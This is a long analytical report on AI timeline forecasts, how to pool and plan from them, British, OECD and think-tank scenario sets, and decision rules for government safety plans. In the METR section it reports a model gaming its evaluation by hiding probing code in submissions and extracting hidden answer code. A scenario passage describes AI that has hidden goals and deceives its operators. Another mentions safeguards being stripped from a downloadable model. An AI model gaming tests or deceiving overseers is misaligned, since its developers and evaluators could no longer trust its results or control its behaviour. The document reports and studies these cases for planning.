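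In late October, the lower quartile of Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI was a date that had already passed. Either some forecasts were out of date, or some forecasters thought an existing system already met the definition.

### Which differences are real disagreements

Some of these forecasts could be correct at the same time. An Automated Coder in 2028 is compatible with AGI in 2050, because software engineering is one occupation and the panel's definition covers every desk job. Under a loose enough definition, AGI may already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3 percent said AGI already existed. The poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

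The AI Impacts median is eight years earlier than the panel's, even though its definition is harder to meet. It covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas the panel's definition covers only non-physical work and allows a higher cost. However, as in the 2023 survey, researchers gave a much later median, now 2098, when asked about the automation of every occupation, and Portfolio reports that the organisers do not know why the difference is so large. If the wording of a question can change the answers that much, an eight-year gap between two surveys is weak evidence that their respondents believe different things.

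Questions about one shared measurement are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours, which would have to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated doubling times of four and 4.5 months, which would put that in February or March 2027. The experts' date implies a doubling time of at least 18 months. Some experts may have doubted that METR's tests could measure a time horizon that long, but most of this gap looks like real disagreement about the speed of progress.

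Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree with each other. In April their medians were two years apart, although they used the same model and the same definition of the Automated Coder. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

People can also expect the same test results and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Someone who shares Erdil's timeline may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that they measure progress towards AGI. That view belongs under the alternative assumption that the gap between tests and real work keeps growing, and isn't a reason to widen the range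 of doubling times.

### How pooling can mislead

To produce one forecast from many, organisers pool people's probabilities. Suppose half the weight goes to a view centred on 2029 with a standard deviation of one year, and the other half to a view centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of five years, both normally distributed. The pooled median *m* is the date at which the first view's chance of a later arrival equals the second view's chance of an earlier one. It is therefore the same number of standard deviations from each centre:

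(m − 2029) ÷ 1 = (2050 − m) ÷ 5

This gives *m* = 2032.5, or mid-2032, which is 3.5 standard deviations from each view's central date. The pooled forecast gives less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arrival during 2032, even though its median falls in that year. Averaging the two central dates gives mid-2039, which both sides also consider unlikely. A company that prepared for 2032 would be about three years late according to one view and about 18 years early according to the other.

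A range of dates for AI's arrival should be split into alternatives when the forecasts form two groups, separated by a long gap in which hardly anyone expects AI to arrive. Dates alone rarely justify a split, but in this case the two groups probably assume different mechanisms. If the earlier group assumes that AI research becomes self-accelerating and the later group assumes that it does not, the planner can build a scenario around each assumption and keep a range of dates within each scenario.

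Planners need to see the individual forecasts, or at least how widely they vary, because a median and quartiles alone cannot reveal this problem. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends plotting the middle half of individual respondents' probability curves alongside the combined forecast. In the example above, about 89 percent of the pooled variance comes from the difference between the two views and 11 percent from uncertainty within them. If the proportions were reversed, the pooled range would describe what most respondents believe, and planners could keep it as a single range.

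On Metaculus, the median forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI is 28 months, but the quartiles are about eight months and nearly ten years. Takeoffs that fast and that slow probably work in different ways, so a plan made for 28 months would be a compromise between them. The question may need splitting by type of takeoff.

Even when the forecasts form one cluster, it is hard to justify how to weight them. AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters are better at forecasting, but according to Sarma and colleagues there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. Forecasters also respond to the same news. FutureSearch (2026) tracked well-known forecasters and found that only one moved their forecast earlier during 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The spread of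 their medians at any one time therefore understates how far they could all move together.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in early 2025. Its median in October 2026 was only seven months later, but the date had moved later and then earlier again in between. The range is also lopsided, with the lower quartile less than three years before the median and the upper quartile almost six years after it. The AI Futures Project says its own distribution is skewed partly because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. If AGI starts to look further away, forecasters' uncertainty about the date may spread over more years.

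### A spread that comes from scoring

In June 2026, METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

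METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a 50 percent time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

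Recording the result as "11 to 270 hours" would treat a choice about how to score cheating as uncertainty about the model. More testing could narrow each confidence interval, but it would not settle that choice, which depends on the decision the estimate is meant to inform. A developer who wants to give the model long projects should count cheating as failure, because a faked result is useless. A security team deciding how tightly to isolate the model should look closely at successful cheating, and would learn more from counting it separately than from including it in the time horizon.

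The choice of scoring rule also affects forecasts. At a doubling time of four months, a model with a time horizon of 11.3 hours is more than 15 months away from a working month of 167 hours, while one with a horizon of 270 hours has already passed it. Planners should choose the scoring rule first, then use its confidence interval.

### Choosing a date to plan for

The median is the right date to plan for only if being a year late is as bad as being a year early. Suppose a safety measure becomes ready at date *x*. Let *L* be the loss for each year it is late, *E* the loss for each year it is early, and *F(x)* the probability that AI arrives before *x*.

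Postponing readiness by a day adds a day of lateness if AI has already arrived, and removes a day of earliness if it has not. The expected cost of postponing is therefore proportional to *L × F(x)*, and the expected saving to *E × (1 − F(x))*. Postponing is worthwhile while the saving is larger. The expected loss is least where the two are equal:

F(x) = E ÷ (E + L)

If *L* is 9 and *E* is 1, the result is 0.1, so the measure should be ready by the 10th percentile of the arrival dates. Only the ratio of *L* to *E* matters, so a planner does not have to estimate either one separately. The table shows the rule applied to both views in the pooling example.

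| L ÷ E | Percentile | View centred on 2029 | View centred on 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| 3 | 25th | April 2028 | August 2046 |
| 9 | 10th | September 2027 | August 2043 |
| 99 | 1st | September 2026 | May 2038 |

The rule can give very unstable results when applied to the pooled forecast. If the short view has 12 percent of the weight, the pooled 10th percentile is December 2029. If it has 8 percent, the date is late 2039. Nobody could defend that four-point difference with evidence, yet it moves the deadline by ten years. This is another reason to split such a range before choosing a date from it.

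### Lead times and missed start dates

Subtracting the lead time from the readiness date gives the latest useful start date. In the short view, a measure that takes two years and has to be ready by September 2027 should have started by September 2025. If the lead time is uncertain, planners should calculate the range of latest useful start dates and use its 10th percentile. For example, if the lead time averages two years with a standard deviation of one year, and is independent of the arrival date, the start date moves six months earlier, to March 2025.

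A measure that takes two or three years to put in place could still be ready before 2030, but not before the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues write that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to take AGI seriously, but wrong for planning such a measure.

When the rule gives a start date in the past, the best remaining choice is to start at once and look for ways to finish sooner, because under the rule's assumptions each further month of delay raises the expected loss. Suppose a government needs three years to set up an AI inspectorate, an idle inspectorate would cost $1 million a month, and each month without one after AGI arrives would cost $3 million. The ratio of late to idle costs is 3, so the government should plan for the 25th percentile. Metaculus's 25th percentile for general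 AI is March 2028, so work should have started in March 2025.

If the government starts in November 2026, the inspectorate will be ready in November 2029. Drawing a straight line between the Metaculus lower quartile and median gives about a 40 percent chance that AGI arrives before then. Finishing a month earlier would save 0.4 × $3 million and cost 0.6 × $1 million, for an expected net gain of about $0.6 million. The government should pay for extra recruiters or temporary staff if they save a month for less than that. It could also start with a small inspectorate for the most dangerous systems.

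With the same costs and lead times, a government that used the expert panel's forecast would reach a very different conclusion. The panel's 25th percentile is about 2042 after allowing for the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so work could begin in about 2039. The two governments differ only in the forecast and the definition of AGI that comes with it, so they should decide which definition describes the systems they want to inspect before they argue about dates.

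### How unequal the costs are

The formula assumes that costs grow in a straight line, so that the fifth year of lateness does as much harm as the first. For some dangers, the harm comes all at once. If stolen model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, let an attacker run the system permanently, a security upgrade that is one month late may be no better than one that is five years late. Suppose any lateness costs a fixed amount *D*. The measure should then be ready when the yearly chance of arrival, given that AI has not yet arrived, rises to

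E ÷ D.

If *D* is 100 times *E*, that threshold is 1 percent a year. The panel's forecast, the latest of those considered, gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, or an average of about 1.7 percent a year from 2026. A planner who accepts that forecast and this ratio would still want the upgrade ready well before 2039, and possibly now. The cost of being early may also not grow linearly. A monitoring tool built for today's models may need replacing before dangerous ones arrive, so a developer who starts very early could pay for it twice.

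*L* is much harder to estimate than *E*, because a planner can budget for idle staff but nobody has data on the harm from being unprepared for AGI. This uncertainty matters less when the range of dates is narrow. In the table above, raising the ratio of *L* to *E* from 9 to 99 moves the deadline by about one year in the short view and five years in the long one. Planners should also count only the harm that the measure would prevent. If an inspectorate would avert 1 percent of the expected damage, its *L* is 1 percent of that damage.

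Sarma and colleagues consider both sides of giving short timelines extra weight. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, dangerous capabilities could spread without safeguards. If the transformation comes only in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for skilled staff, testing facilities and monitoring, which are useful anyway. In the formula, *L* is large and *E* is close to zero.

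Money spent on speculative dangers, however, is not available for present ones. Premature regulation can also favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source developers and discourage research. Sarma and colleagues note that these drawbacks are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and delayed, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. The formula does not prevent this, because the percentile approaches zero as *L* grows. It helps to limit *L* to the harm that a measure would prevent, but someone still has to estimate how well the measure works.

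Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different measures. The first is strongest for a government testing team, which has a low *E* because it is useful in almost any future, and the second for strict licensing of AI developers, which could do a lot of damage if it came ten years too soon. Giving short timelines the same extra weight in every decision would make the licensing too early or the testing team too late. A government could use the same range of dates for both, planning the testing team for the 10th percentile and the licensing for the 40th. Choosing the 40th percentile assumes that being a year late does only one and a half times as much harm as being a year early, so the government should check whether it believes this about licensing before it accepts the later date.

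## Building a scenario set for governments

A government that gave each of ten factors five possible values would have 9,765,625 combinations to consider. Sorting the factors first reduces that number. Suppose planners agree on four factors, leave three as ranges, and treat the other three as alternatives, one with three options and the others with two each. Only the alternatives multiply, giving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which a small team could discuss in a day.

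The number of scenarios can quickly climb again. The disputes over self-accelerating research, present methods and the difficulty of alignment each have three possibilities, which makes 27 combinations. Planners need a way to discard the combinations that make no sense and then choose a few of the rest.

### Removing inconsistent combinations

Planners can use *morphological analysis* to discard combinations. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed this method in the 1940s for problems with many factors that are hard to quantify. Planners list the possible outcomes for each factor, check whether each pair of outcomes could occur in the same future, and drop every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

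Three of the 27 combinations, for example, have AI research continuing to accelerate even though present methods have stalled and progress has nearly stopped. These outcomes contradict each other, so removing the three combinations, one for each view of alignment, leaves 24. A stall may be compatible with a burst of rapid progress, because the burst could come first. Planners have to decide which year each outcome describes before they can tell.

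Checking pairs of values for compatibility takes far less work than checking every full combination. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors and 1,125 pairs of values. At one minute per check, the pairs would take about 19 hours and the full combinations more than 18 years. Finding one incompatible pair eliminates all 390,625 combinations that contain it.

The method can miss contradictions that involve three factors. Suppose many companies compete to build the most advanced AI, each new model needs ten times as much electricity as the last, and the electricity supply stops growing. Any two of these could be true together, but probably not all three. Planners should therefore read each surviving combination as a whole.

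Teams also have to distinguish impossible combinations of assumptions from unlikely ones. If a team rules out every combination that its members find hard to believe, the scenarios will only reflect what the team already expected.

### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office, which advises ministers, used this method in 2023. Officials chose five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. Testing the outcomes against each other cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

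A few judgements can have a large effect in a set this small. Rejecting one pair as incompatible removes eight of the 32 combinations. Rejecting a second pair, if it involves two other factors, brings the total removed to 14. Anyone who wants to challenge the final scenarios should therefore start with the pairs that the officials rejected.

The officials acknowledged weaknesses in the first set. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), they consulted more than 70 experts but worked quickly, to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and may have missed some evidence. They also deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation on a scale from 1 to 5. The office then listed stronger international collaboration among the "low regret" areas for policy, partly because problems were harder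 to manage without it. This may well be right, but the officials could not use a set with no cooperative future to find out which problems would remain if countries worked together.

For the 2026 scenario set, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. It kept the earlier uncertainties with small changes and treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption. It rewrote all the scenarios and added a more favourable one, Augmented Growth.

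| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the scenario narratives. A few differ elsewhere in the document. Slow Burn, for example, scores 2 for access in an annex.

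Separating job losses from adoption made the set more useful. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, and businesses use AI widely in both. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace staff, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment reaches recession levels. A labour ministry would need different plans for these two futures even if it knew exactly how capable AI would be.

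### Sorting the British assumptions

Planners can sort the Government Office for Science's assumptions into agreed, alternative and range-valued ones, although the office does not do so itself. The clearest agreed assumption is the minimum level of capability. Even a capability score of 1 means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. In both slow scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. Similarly, the lowest adoption score still means widespread use, and the highest security score still allows some malicious use.

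Every scenario also assumes, purely by convention, that the UK government does not intervene, so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. Nobody expects the government to do nothing until 2030, so planners should not list its inaction among their expectations. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for instance, leading American companies merge into a partnership with the US government.

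Some of the document's key findings do not hold in every scenario, so not all of them can be treated as agreed assumptions. For example, the document finds that the market for the most advanced AI will probably remain highly concentrated, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The office presents its findings as themes that recur in "most or all futures", so planners have to check each one against all five scenarios. The finding that global competition will continue holds in all five, since rivalry persists even in Augmented Growth.

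The main alternatives are the three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030.

- If it slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks.
- If it continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer.
- If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

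The second and third trajectories differ in mechanism as well as speed. AI automates a large share of AI research in both, but shortages of chips and good data produce diminishing returns in the second, while research speeds itself up in the third. Progress on the slow trajectory is slow for two different reasons. Slow Burn assumes limits in computing power, data and the design of current systems, while Open Frontier assumes a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of chips. Such a conflict could end suddenly and let progress resume, so a government in Open Frontier would have more reason to keep its emergency plans current.

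The scores from 1 to 5 have no units, although they resemble ranges. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, so averaging the scores would be meaningless. The scale also changes over time, because the office defines the ends of the scale relative to current AI and to what is plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 in 2026 therefore describes a stronger system than a 1 did in 2023.

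Each scenario also uses only one score per factor, so planners have to add the ranges themselves. In Take-Off, AI systems surpass experts from 2029. A department whose security upgrade will finish in 2028 would be ready in time, but it should also test its plan against the same scenario with that date moved to 2027.

The health department changed the sorting for its own purposes by treating high capability as a baseline. It thought the important question was how the health system would deploy and govern AI. It used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This let the department study adoption in more depth, but also turned a disputed alternative into an agreed assumption. If hospitals trained fewer radiologists because they expected capable AI, they could be short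 of staff in Slow Burn, a scenario the department did not test.

### Combinations the British set leaves out

The Government Office for Science warns that its scenarios generally assume that higher capability leads to higher adoption. Accordingly, every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The office accepts that adoption of very capable AI could stay low if access were restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persisted, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. A government's plan to learn about dangerous systems from accidents in ordinary businesses could fail if the most capable systems stayed inside a few laboratories. Testing the plan against the five scenarios would not reveal this weakness.

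The office mentions several other limits. Shortages of computing power, data and energy could restrict widespread use in many futures. Public trust might be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led governments to intervene. The uncertainties do not focus on social effects such as loneliness or job quality, although the narratives discuss some of them.

For safety planning, the set's most serious gap is that it has no scenario in which capabilities take off but AI systems do what their operators want. The only scenario with a takeoff, Take-Off, has the lowest security score, and its AI has hidden goals, deceives its operators and controls critical systems. In the missing scenario, the main danger might be the small group of people giving the orders, and better alignment methods would not remove that danger. The 2023 set came closer to including such a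 future with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In 2026 the office merged that scenario with one about unpredictable AI and lowered the safety score to 1.

A set of five scenarios will always leave some gaps, because covering every pair of extremes among six two-ended factors takes at least six. Planners can decide which pairs matter most to their own plan and add a scenario if one of those pairs is missing. A team responsible for AI safety should probably add a takeoff with well-behaved systems, even if the health department doesn't need it.

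### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers capability alone, with scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, those scores barely change by 2030. If it accelerates, the seven non-physical abilities reach 5, while physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach 4.

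Each trajectory also has a rule for extending time horizons, which makes this set easier to check than the British one. For software tasks, Hobbs and colleagues start from a time horizon of 137 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and a doubling time of seven months. The last column below shows the results of applying their rules over the 56 months from October 2025, when their evidence ends, to June 2030.

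| Trajectory | Rule | Time horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at twice the starting value | 4.6 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last | About 58 hours |
| Continues | Doubling time stays at seven months | About 585 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | About 91,000 hours |

The OECD paper gives a time horizon of two days if progress slows and 24 days if it continues. Those figures match the calculation only if a day means 24 hours of work. A planner who read them as working days would underestimate the difficulty of the tasks by a factor of three, since 585 hours, the figure for continued progress, is about three and a half working months. For accelerating progress, the paper gives only "more than one month", which is sensible because June 2030 is 14 months before the formula gives an infinite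 time horizon.

Recent measurements have already exceeded the lowest trajectory. The Government Office for Science cites a time horizon of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month in which the OECD published its paper. METR had changed its test suite in the meantime, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the one in the scenario, but it is more than twice the level at which the scenario assumed progress would stall. Progress could still stall at a higher level, so planners who want to keep this scenario should restart it from the latest measurement.

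There is good reason to keep a plateau scenario, because the British set excludes it. Hobbs and colleagues consider a plateau at roughly the 2025 level plausible and compare it with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Against it, they argue that some new algorithms will probably appear by 2030 and that further scaling should bring at least small gains. A complete halt is therefore unlikely, but governments can still use the scenario to test how plans that depend on better AI, such as automating safety research, would fare if progress stalled.

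In the main trajectories, different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Since this may not happen, the paper adds two variants to each trajectory. In one, Forgetful AI, systems become good at planning and creative work but cannot reliably learn anything new after training. This could matter for safety testing, because a test before release is more informative about a system that stays the same than about one that keeps learning on the job. Planners can use variants like this to explore one important difference without building a whole new set of scenarios.

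The similarities between the OECD and British sets are weak evidence that either is right, because the two groups shared people and ideas. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, is among the outside experts the British office thanks for advice or peer review. The nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper included a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments. Members of that report's writing team also gave input.

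### Speed and concentration

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives more weight to who controls the technology. Its first variable is whether automated research rapidly increases capabilities or progress levels off. Its second is whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. The think tank also considered further factors and wrote five scenarios, each with two endings.

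The concentration of AI development can reverse the ranking of plans, as speed can. If two companies build all the most advanced systems, inspectors need to visit only those two. If thousands of people can download and modify similar systems, inspection achieves little, and money spent on defending hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks would do more good. The British set includes this factor under distribution and access, but the OECD set omits it, so a government designing an inspection regime could not rely on the OECD set alone.

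The two endings also let planners see what happens when an assumption fails partway through. In the Plateau scenario, AI runs short of high-quality data, agents struggle with long tasks and investors lose interest. In 2027 a fictional company makes a last attempt with a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and society has time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, and within months a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download. By December, outsiders have removed its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

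The second ending contradicts the scenario's baseline assumption that capabilities have hit a hard ceiling. That makes it a good test for governments that might relax after a year or two of slow progress. It is less useful for estimating how long governments would have to react, because the Centre for Future Generations chose the dates to tell a story. Planners should try other dates.

### Whether to attach probabilities

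The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. Hobbs and colleagues also decline to assign probabilities, because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. They report that the experts they consulted expected AI in 2030 to resemble the "slows" or "continues" trajectories, although all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

Climate researchers had a similar dispute after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* the next year that policymakers could not judge how serious a danger was without knowing how likely it was, and that they would make up their own probabilities if experts gave them none. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human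 choices, so nobody can estimate their probabilities the way scientists do for physical quantities.

Later events partly supported Schneider's warning. Although the emissions pathways came without probabilities, many studies came to treat one with very high emissions, known as RCP8.5, as the expected future, describing it as "business as usual". In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued, also in *Nature*, that this was misleading because such high emissions had become increasingly implausible. Other researchers defended the pathway, pointing out that it matched cumulative emissions up to that time.

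Readers of AI scenarios could also mistakenly treat every scenario as equally likely. In the British set, this would give a 40 percent chance that progress slows, 40 percent that it continues and 20 percent that it takes off. In the OECD set, it would give a 50 percent chance that progress stalls or slows. These numbers depend only on how many scenarios each set includes for each trajectory.

Attaching probabilities to the five British scenarios would not solve the problem, because the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 percent. A detailed story is also less likely than the broad development it illustrates. Suppose the chance of a takeoff by 2030 is 20 percent. If there is then a 50 percent chance that the systems have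 hidden goals, and a further 50 percent chance that cooperation between countries has collapsed, the full story has a probability of 5 percent. A minister who heard "5 percent" might mistake it for the chance of a takeoff, which is 20 percent.

Planners can avoid both problems by attaching probabilities to the alternatives (progress slows, continues or takes off by a given date) rather than to the detailed scenarios. If they define the boundaries between the alternatives clearly, exactly one will happen. They can then use the scenarios to work out what each outcome might involve.

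Governments often need only a rough probability. Suppose a programme costs £50 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage, but only if AI takes off. It is worth funding if the chance of a takeoff is above 2.5 percent. Advisers whose estimates range from 5 to 40 percent should therefore all support it, despite their disagreement. If the programme cost £400 million, the threshold would be 20 percent, and their disagreement would affect the decision. Advisers have the strongest case for refusing to give probabilities when they have no basis even for a range. If they do have a range and withhold it, the minister has to guess.

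### Experiments on scenario exercises

Scenario planners often claim that their exercises make people less overconfident. In experiments that the management researcher Paul Schoemaker reported in a 1993 paper, people tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios than before. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges are typically too narrow. Far fewer than 90 percent of the ranges they call "90 percent certain" contain the true value. However, a range can be too wide to help a planner even if it is unlikely to be wrong, such as a forecast that AGI will arrive between next year and 2500.

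In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that imagining how something could happen distorted experts' forecasts by making it seem more likely. He asked experts to consider possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. When they worked through more detailed scenarios, they gave higher probabilities to many of the possibilities, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. This was especially common among experts who were open to many points of view, even though they were usually the better forecasters.

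The same could happen in a workshop on AI. An official might first put the chance of a takeoff at 10 percent. After reading separate stories about a takeoff in an American company, in a Chinese state project and through a new algorithm, the official might give them 6, 5 and 4 percent. If the stories don't overlap, that adds up to 15 percent, more than the first estimate. When scenarios are not mutually exclusive, nobody would notice the error, because there is no correct total to compare the numbers with.

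Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported more favourable results in 2013. In their experiment with management students, scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. This suggests the exercise can help people think about a decision, but students working on a classroom case have less at stake than officials who must defend a budget.

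These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Scenarios may help people notice possibilities and still distort their sense of how likely each one is. Governments can reduce the distortion by asking participants, before they read the stories, to assign probabilities that add up to 100 percent across a set of outcomes that don't overlap. Participants who later want to change their numbers should have to name the new fact or argument that persuaded them.

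## Comparing safety plans across scenarios

Once planners have a set of scenarios, they can estimate how well each plan would do in each one. Few plans do best in every scenario, so planners also need a rule for choosing among them. Some rules require a probability for every scenario, which the British and OECD teams declined to give. Others don't use probabilities but require other inputs, such as a full list of rival plans.

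### A worked comparison

Suppose a government is considering three safety plans. It could wait for clear evidence of danger. It could begin a crash programme, with emergency laws and a large budget from the start. Or it could adopt a staged plan, building a small evaluation team and a small emergency unit now and expanding both when agreed signposts appear. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100 and reflect both the harm a plan prevents and its cost.

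| Plan | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 90 | 50 | 5 | 65 |
| Crash programme | 40 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Staged plan | 75 | 75 | 50 | 20 |

Waiting does very well if progress slows, because the government spends little and faces no emergency. The crash programme does best in a takeoff but wastes money and obstructs useful products if progress slows. The last column gives each plan's largest regret across the three scenarios. In a takeoff the best score is 70, so waiting has a regret of 65 and the staged plan 20.

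### What each rule needs to know

The *expected value* of a plan is the average of its scores, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Suppose the government's advisers agree on a 30 percent chance that progress continues but disagree about *p*, the probability of a takeoff. The chance that progress slows is then 0.7 − *p*, and the expected scores are:

- waiting: 78 − 85p
- crash programme: 46 + 30p
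- staged plan: 75 − 25p

The staged plan has the highest expected score for any takeoff probability between 5 percent and about 53 percent. Two advisers who estimate that probability at 10 percent and 50 percent can therefore support the same plan without settling their dispute.

A small error in the scores could change either adviser's choice and end their agreement. The staged plan leads by 12.5 points at 30 percent, but it beats waiting by only three points at 10 percent and the crash programme by only 1.5 at 50 percent. The range in which the staged plan is best also depends on the agreed probability of "continues". If that probability were 10 percent, the range would be about 18 to 60 percent.

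Under *minimax regret*, planners choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the staged plan. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, trace the rule to the statistician L. J. Savage, who offered it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities. Planners must score every plan in every scenario, but they don't need probabilities.

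Savage also described the rule's faults. It can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. At a takeoff probability of 1 percent, for example, waiting has the higher expected score, but minimax regret still selects the staged plan. In a group, a view counts equally however many people hold it, and participants can manipulate the result by lying about how they weight different futures. The rule may also fail to identify a single best plan. If someone proposed a fourth plan that scored 100 in a takeoff and zero otherwise, the staged plan's largest regret would rise to 50, the same as the crash programme's. The new plan's largest regret would be 90, so the rule would not select it, but adding it would remove the reason for preferring the staged plan to the crash programme.

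*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any plan that meets a minimum standard. If the government requires at least 50 points in every scenario, only the staged plan passes. If it requires 40, the crash programme passes too, and if it requires 55, no plan does. Planners therefore have to justify the threshold, but their scores can be much less precise because they only have to judge whether a plan is good enough in each scenario. The other two rules require a point to be worth the same in every scenario, so someone has to decide how much wasted public money is as bad as a given risk of losing control of an AI system.

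### How different scores change the choice

The staged plan's score of 50 in a takeoff assumes that the government can expand its teams in time. If expansion came too late to do much good, the score might be 20. The staged plan would then have the best expected score only if the probability of a takeoff were between 10 and about 34 percent, and its largest regret would equal the crash programme's. At a score of 10, the crash programme would be the minimax-regret choice, although the staged plan would still have the best expected score between 15 and about 30 percent.

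The crash programme's scores are also debatable. If most of its money went to things that are useful even if progress slows, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, it might score 75 in that scenario. Its largest regret would then fall to 15, below the staged plan's 20, and it would have the best expected score at any takeoff probability above 22.5 percent. Advisers who agree about the forecast could therefore still disagree about the plan because they expect the money to buy different things.

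The scores are invented, so they are not evidence for any of the three plans. A real government should find out which scores its choice depends on and have people other than a plan's designers estimate them.

### Robust Decision Making

In the comparison above, planners choose between fixed plans. Robust Decision Making, a method that RAND researchers developed, also uses the results to improve the plans. Planners propose a plan, test it in many futures, find the futures in which it fails, revise it and test it again. To decide whether a plan is robust, Lempert and colleagues compare it with the alternatives and judge it by the values of different groups, since people may disagree about what counts as success.

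Planners first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. A computer model then calculates how each plan performs in each future, for hundreds to millions of combinations. The model has to produce varied futures, even if it cannot predict the correct one, because a plan may look robust only because nobody has tested it against a future in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues would therefore rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one.

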